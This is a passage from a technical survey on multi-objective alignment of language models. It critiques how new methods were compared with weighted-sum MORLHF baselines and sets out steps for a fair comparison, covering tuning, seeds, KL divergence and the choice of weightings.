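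Still, the 12.8% improvement shows only that decoding beat averaging at that weighting. To find out whether either method gave a good compromise, the researchers would have needed a MORLHF run at equal weights and the KL divergence of every model.

They also compared decoding with MODPO on a safety task, where both methods used direct preference optimisation. MODPO did slightly better on average over three training runs, but the test had only 200 prompts, so this small difference is uncertain.

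### One equal weighting and a GPT-4 judge

Yang, Liu and colleagues used LLaMA2-Chat-7B to compare MetaAligner with equal-weight MORLHF. GPT-4 compared each answer with the dataset's own answer on one objective at a time. The objectives were harmlessness, helpfulness and humour on the Anthropic dataset, and instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness on UltraFeedback.

The table shows each method's win rate in per cent. The first row is not in the published comparison. Its figures are MetaAligner's final win rates minus the reported improvements.

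| Method | Harmless | Helpful | Humour | Average, Anthropic data | Average, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 52.5 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 56.6 | 15.9 |
| MORLHF | 62.8 | 51.2 | 77.5 | 63.8 | 31.4 |
| "MODPO" | 65.0 | 64.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 | 34.1 |
| MetaAligner, 1.1 billion parameters | 62.5 | 75.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 28.3 |
| MetaAligner, 7 billion parameters | 77.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 80.8 | 49.8 |

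MORLHF improved on the original model by 7 points on the Anthropic data and nearly doubled its win rate on UltraFeedback. The smallest MetaAligner did worse than MORLHF on UltraFeedback. On the Anthropic data, it beat MORLHF by nearly 8 points on average, but only because of helpfulness, as MORLHF was slightly ahead on harmlessness and humour.

The low helpfulness score of 51.2% is the only result that Yang, Liu and colleagues link to the choice of weights. They give it as an example of how poorly chosen weights can seriously harm some objectives. MORLHF lowered helpfulness by nearly 4 points from the original model while raising harmlessness by 10 and humour by 15. A run with more weight on helpfulness might have had a better average, so the comparison cannot show that MetaAligner beats the best MORLHF compromise.

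Equal weights may not have given the objectives equal influence. The highest scores in the training data were 4.19 for harmlessness, 3.03 for helpfulness and 1.58 for humour. Those scores came from existing reward models. The MORLHF runs used newly trained ones, which could also have differed in scale.

The weights chosen for MORLHF are less likely to explain the advantage of the larger MetaAligner models. The 7-billion-parameter version beat MORLHF on all seven objectives, and changing the weights would probably not raise every MORLHF score at once. Other differences between the methods could still have contributed.

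MORLHF and MetaAligner learned from feedback of different quality. MORLHF used reward models based on GPT-2-large and trained on samples from half of the training data, while MetaAligner learned directly from pairs of better and worse responses. On UltraFeedback, GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results. MetaAligner therefore learned directly from the judge's preferences, which MORLHF received only through a much smaller model.

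The starting models also differed. Before reinforcement learning, Yang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-Chat-7B on the highest-ranked responses in the two datasets, and they call the result a "sub-optimal" starting point. MetaAligner kept the original chat model and rewrote its answers. Meta had already trained the chat model with human feedback, so fine-tuning it to imitate responses in an older dataset could have made it less helpful. The comparison does not include the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, so readers cannot tell which stage lowered helpfulness.

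For the "MODPO" row, Yang, Liu and colleagues implemented a different algorithm, controllable direct preference optimisation, which writes target scores into the prompt. They trained it with the highest target on every objective. The results therefore do not test the method that Zhou and colleagues proposed.

### Settings kept from single-reward training

In most of these comparisons, the researchers seem to have put little effort into tuning MORLHF. Rame and colleagues used default settings for every run, and Shi and colleagues trained MORLHF with the configuration they had used for single objectives. Fixed settings make it easier to see the effect of changing the reward, but they do not give MORLHF its best result at every weighting.

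A fixed β can make the KL penalty heavier relative to the reward in the middle of the front. MORLHF models there then stay closer to the reference model and can look weak on a plot that shows only rewards. With two uncorrelated, standardised rewards, multiplying β by 0.71 at equal weighting would roughly correct for this.

This may have affected Rame and colleagues' tests at the equal weighting. If the MORLHF model was too restricted, Rewarded Soups could have matched it without approaching the best achievable compromise. Their Reuters result suggests that MORLHF could outperform averaging under default settings, so the problem was not severe on every task.

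The papers on Rewards-in-Context, multi-objective decoding and MetaAligner did not include best-of-n as a baseline, although each team already had reward models and test prompts. Best-of-2, which draws two responses and keeps the better one, would have been an especially natural comparison for the last two methods. Decoding with two objectives and rewriting with the 7-billion-parameter MetaAligner each need roughly as much compute per query as best-of-2, excluding scoring.

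## Designing a baseline that is a fair test

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, argued about weighted sums a few years before language model researchers did. They had proposed specialised optimisers that adjust how much each task's gradient contributes to an update, and reported that these beat training on a weighted sum of the task losses. In 2022, two groups reran the comparisons with carefully tuned weighted sums, and most of the advantage disappeared.

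### The precedent from multi-task learning

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested the simplest weighted sum, which gives every task the same weight. With standard protections against overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, no specialised optimiser consistently beat equal weighting on three image benchmarks.

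Kurin and colleagues found the same in reinforcement learning, on simulated robot tasks. Earlier papers had reported that an optimiser called PCGrad beat the plain sum on 10 of these tasks. The plain sum did as well as PCGrad once Kurin and colleagues normalised the rewards differently, stored more past experience and regularised the policy. On 50 tasks, no optimiser was significantly better than the plain sum. One run took about 15 hours with the plain sum but more than a week with three of the optimisers.

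Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) also varied the weights in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They trained models to translate English into French and one other language, with nine weightings and six learning rates, which made 54 models for each front. With Chinese or German as the other language, every specialised optimiser reached a point on the weighted-sum front. With Romanian, which had far less data, a single weighting near (0.3, 0.7) gave the best test results on both languages, and the specialised optimisers did worse.

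The optimisers reached different points on the front, so their ranking depended on the weights used for scoring. On French and Chinese, MGDA beat GradNorm and PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score, but lost to both at equal weights. A well-chosen weighted sum beat all three at every scoring weight.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) replied in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* with a proof that weighted sums generally miss some Pareto-optimal models when a linear network has too few hidden units to fit every task. In one experiment, they trained networks with a single hidden unit to predict the torques of three robot arms. They fitted 100,000 models with random task weights, and nearly all of them favoured one or two arms. MGDA found balanced models that none of these weightings had reached.

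Hu and colleagues write that they aim to refute the idea that existing theory explains the 2022 experiments, not the experiments themselves. They also prove that, with one hidden unit, a weighted sum can reach the whole Pareto front if the signs of the tasks' best predictors can be flipped so that no two correlate negatively. This is always possible with two tasks, so in this setting a weighted sum can miss part of the front only when there are at least three.

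### How far the precedent carries over

Hu and colleagues show that choosing at random between two networks removes the limitation, so it is less serious for language models, which already sample their responses.

The good results for weighted sums carry over only partly to language models. Xin and colleagues left reinforcement learning as an open question. The robot experiments had a separate goal for each task, and a large enough network can do well on every task. Xin and colleagues improved the whole front by making their models deeper. But a larger language model still cannot both answer a dangerous question and refuse it. In Lu and Jiang's language-model experiments, linear weighting held up well on some models and poorly on others.

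The aims also differ. The specialised optimisers were meant to find a better compromise, while many of the newer language-model methods are meant to offer a range of compromises with less compute than training 54 models per front. The precedent is therefore a good reason to doubt that a method has better trade-offs than MORLHF if the MORLHF runs had little tuning, but not to doubt that it achieves similar trade-offs with less compute.

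### Running the comparison

A researcher can follow these steps in order, and a reviewer can check a paper against them.

1. Write down the claim before training anything. Better trade-offs at a given weighting, wider coverage of the front and lower cost are different claims, and each needs a different baseline.

2. Give every method the same weightings or the same total compute, depending on the claim. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, 11 MORLHF runs took 101.94 GPU hours and their own single model took 8.95. One MORLHF run therefore took about 9.3, so with equal compute MORLHF would cover only one weighting. Equal weightings test the quality of the trade-offs, and equal compute tests what a budget can buy. The compute should include tuning.

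3. Start every method from the same model, because an extra round of fine-tuning can damage one objective before reinforcement learning begins. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, started all their methods from the same instruction-tuned models and skipped supervised fine-tuning.

4. Tune the learning rate and β at each weighting, and give the new method the same number of trials. The best learning rate is the one with the highest penalised reward on validation prompts. A smaller β nearly always raises the average reward, so the researcher should instead choose the β that brings KL divergence close to the rival's.

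5. Report the KL divergence of every plotted model, and repeat the runs with several random seeds for every method. Lee and colleagues give averages over five seeds for their own method and four others but not for MORLHF, so their claim to match or exceed MORLHF rests on plotted fronts.

6. Fix the rule for choosing checkpoints. A reasonable rule is to keep one checkpoint per weighting, the one with the highest penalised reward on validation prompts, and to report its results on separate test prompts.

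7. Score the results with reward models that no method used for training or selection. When Lee and colleagues did this, their method stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context did far worse than it had under the original reward models.

Tuning is the step researchers are most likely to skimp on, and running several seeds cannot make up for poor tuning. Xin and colleagues simulated the common shortcut of trying three learning rates, each ten times the one before. Across nine searches with different starting values, the standard deviation of the best result was six to seven times the standard deviation between seeds at the best learning rate. A new method can therefore beat a baseline by several times the variation between seeds just because its learning rate happened to be better tuned.

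A full search would take about 500 GPU hours, since it means training 54 MORLHF models at 9.3 GPU hours each. A compromise that needs less compute is to tune only at the two ends of the weighting range and at the equal weighting, then use the settings from the nearest of these three points for every other weighting.

The rule for choosing checkpoints can also change the result of a close comparison. On a benchmark of 40 facial attributes, Xin and colleagues measured test errors of 9.23% for the weighted sum and 9.53% for MGDA. The errors were 8.73% and 9.24% on the validation images, which they had also used to choose the checkpoints. Comparing MGDA's validation error with the weighted sum's test error would make the two methods look almost equal.

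### Spending six training runs

If there is only enough compute for a few MORLHF runs, evenly spaced weights may waste some of them, because the resulting models can have very unevenly spaced rewards. A better plan is to train models at the two extreme weights first, which gives the range of each reward. Each later run then uses a weight between those of the two neighbouring models whose rewards are furthest apart, after dividing each reward by its range.

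The weighting for the new run is the one at which the two neighbours tie. If they average (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), and a₁ is larger than b₁, the first weight is

w₁ = (b₂ − a₂) / [ (b₂ − a₂) + (a₁ − b₁) ]

At the weighting that gives two neighbouring models the same weighted reward, any model with a higher weighted reward lies beyond the straight line between the two. If a well-trained run at that weighting finds no such model, the front is straight there and the gap needs no more runs.

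As an example, we use the angular front from the discussion of hypervolume, with corners at (0, 1), (0.35, 0.98), (0.8, 0.8), (0.98, 0.35) and (1, 0), and assume that every run reaches its best model.

| Run | First weight | Reason | Average rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | end of the range | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | end of the range | (0, 1) |
| 3 | 0.5 | runs 1 and 2 tie | (0.8, 0.8) |
| 4 | 0.8 | runs 1 and 3 tie | (0.98, 0.35) |
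| 5 | 0.2 | runs 2 and 3 tie | (0.35, 0.98) |
| 6 | 0.71 | runs 3 and 4 tie | no better than run 3 or 4 |

Five runs find all five corners, whereas weights of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 found only three. Six evenly spaced weights would also find all five here, but only because the rewards have similar scales. If the second reward's scale were eight times as large, even spacing would miss the corner originally at (0.98, 0.35). Under the plan, runs 3 to 6 would use weights of 0.89, 0.97, 0.67 and 0.95 on the first reward and again find all five corners.

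Real averages are noisy, so the researcher should choose the weightings on validation prompts and stop adding new ones between two neighbours once their results differ by little more than the measurement error. The sixth run might then be more useful as a second seed at the weighting that matters most to the claim. The rival method should be tested at the same six weightings.

Adapting the weights does not always help. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains a population of policies for robot control, compared adapted weights with fixed weights and with weights redrawn at random at every update. All three gave similar returns on a simulated running cheetah. The plan mainly protects against a badly spaced grid.

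A paper's "preference" can also mean a target balance between the results. *Preference-Aware Pareto Steering for Multi-Task Speech LLMs* (2026) adjusts the weights during training until the model reaches the requested balance, and the final weights were far from the requested numbers. A MORLHF run that uses the requested numbers as weights is not aiming for that balance, so a fair baseline must search for the weights that produce it.

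### One model with the weighting as an input

A cheaper baseline, and sometimes a stronger one, is a single model trained on the scalarised reward at many weightings. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and a random weighting.
2. Write the weighting into the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".
3. Sample a response and score it with every reward model.
4. Take the weighted sum and update the model as in MORLHF.

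With PPO, the value model also needs the weighting as an input, because the expected score depends on it. With GRPO, every response in a group should have the same weighting, or the advantages will partly reflect differences between weightings.

This training maximises the average of the MORLHF objectives over the weightings drawn. A perfectly flexible model could maximise each objective separately, so it would give the exact MORLHF solution at every weighting. In practice, all the weightings share one set of parameters and split the training time.

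Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which Kaiwen Wang and colleagues published in 2024, is an early method for building the weighting of objectives into a language model's parameters. It keeps separate copies of some parameters for each objective and averages them according to the weighting. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this step in the attention layers. Rewarded Soups also averages parameters, but only after training. CLP samples weightings during training and optimises the averaged model, so it improves the intermediate compromises directly.

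According to Gupta and colleagues, CLP performed about as well when the objectives shared more of their parameters. They also report that writing the weighting into the prompt as well could make the model more steerable, meaning that its answers changed more with the weighting. The disadvantage is that the server has to average the parameters again for each new weighting.

Gupta and colleagues put the weighting only in the prompt. Their method, MO-ODPO, samples two responses, marks the one with the higher weighted sum as preferred, and trains on the pair with direct preference optimisation. They gave all the methods comparable compute and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to judge the answers. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15% higher than its rivals'. The simple baseline described above, reinforcement learning with the weighting in the prompt, came closer to it than Rewarded Soups or Rewards-in-Context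 did, so a comparison that leaves this baseline out may omit the strongest competitor.

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains Multi-Objective Control (MOC) on 11 weightings. MOC also writes the weighting into the prompt, but it adds a penalty when the average rewards are too far from the weights. With a weight of 0.8, the penalty pushes the average reward towards 0.8, so MOC is not a pure weighted-sum baseline.

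The table gives the hypervolumes that He and colleagues reported:

| Method | Weightings | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 11 | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| MORLHF | 5 | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 11 | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| Rewarded Soups | 11 | 6.10 | 8.91 |

MOC leads MORLHF by 13% on harmlessness and helpfulness. On the quarter circle, hypervolume was 10.5% higher with 11 perfect models than with five, so the extra weightings could explain much of this lead. They are very unlikely to explain the result for humour, where MOC's hypervolume is more than double MORLHF's.

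He and colleagues also measured whether the rewards changed in the same order as the weights. MOC and MORLHF both had perfect rank correlations of 1.00. The reported p-values were 0.00000005 for MOC and 0.017 for MORLHF, but they differ only because MOC was tested at 11 weightings and MORLHF at five. Five points fall into perfect order, forwards or backwards, by chance once in 60 tries, and 11 points do so about once in 20 million.

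### Which weightings to train on

A conditioned model does not need a grid, but its developer still has to decide how often to draw each weighting. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. With α = 1, all weightings are equally likely. Lower values favour the ends of the range, and higher values favour the middle.

The wrong value of α can badly degrade the model. On assistant data, Gupta and colleagues found that a low α produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but not balance the two. On summarisation, a high α made the model give nearly the same compromise whatever the weighting. Lee and colleagues found that α = 5 was the best of three settings for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

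Lee and colleagues therefore let the distribution of weightings change during training. Their method, MAESTRO, starts with all weightings equally likely. In each round it scores a small batch of responses at random weightings, shifts the distribution towards the weightings with the lowest weighted scores, and trains the model on weightings drawn from it.

With the same grid for every method, MAESTRO had a hypervolume of 10.59 on harmlessness and helpfulness. The next best method in the paper's seed tables was Bone Soups, at 9.48. Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups that averages models trained on mixed objectives. On summarisation, MAESTRO and Bone Soups were practically tied, at 1.478 and 1.470.

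One weakness of the rule is that a low score does not always mean a weighting needs more training. On the quarter circle, even a perfect model has its lowest weighted reward at the equal weighting, so MAESTRO could keep favouring the middle even when no improvement is possible there. Measuring the shortfall from the best possible score would avoid this, but estimating that score would require separate MORLHF runs.

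### A gap in the grid or a failure to generalise

Filling a gap between two MORLHF runs requires another run, even if both models are optimal. A conditioned model accepts every weighting, but it may respond badly to those that were rare or absent in training, in which case it needs better training.

In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) found a related failure in MO-ODPO. Its responses at different weightings received heavily overlapping rewards, so changing the weighting often made little difference.

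Suppose MORLHF has models on the quarter circle trained with first weights of 0.3 and 0.5. The better of them gives a user with weights (0.4, 0.6) a weighted reward of 0.709, against a best possible 0.721. If a conditioned model's average rewards at those weights are (0.60, 0.75), its weighted reward is only 0.69. The conditioned model can be given any weights, but this user would be better off with a neighbouring MORLHF model.

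Scoring a conditioned model's responses at every weighting, as with separate MORLHF runs, can detect some of these failures. When scored at a weighting of 0.4, its answers to a request for 0.4 should do at least as well as its answers to a request for 0.5. To test generalisation, researchers have to leave some weightings out of training. He and colleagues tried four random sets of unseen weightings, and MOC beat Rewards-in-Context in most cases, but they did not train MORLHF at those weightings to show how much better the results could have been.

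### Warning signs

- The new method has more weightings than MORLHF, and the main evidence is hypervolume or a p-value.
- The new method had its settings tuned, while MORLHF kept those from single-reward training.
- The plots show rewards without KL divergence.
- The methods started from different models.
- The same reward models trained, selected and scored the answers.
- The new method has results from several seeds, but MORLHF does not.
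- A MORLHF model scores lower at its own weighting than a model trained at another weighting with no higher KL divergence.
- The researchers tested a conditioned model only at the weightings used in training.
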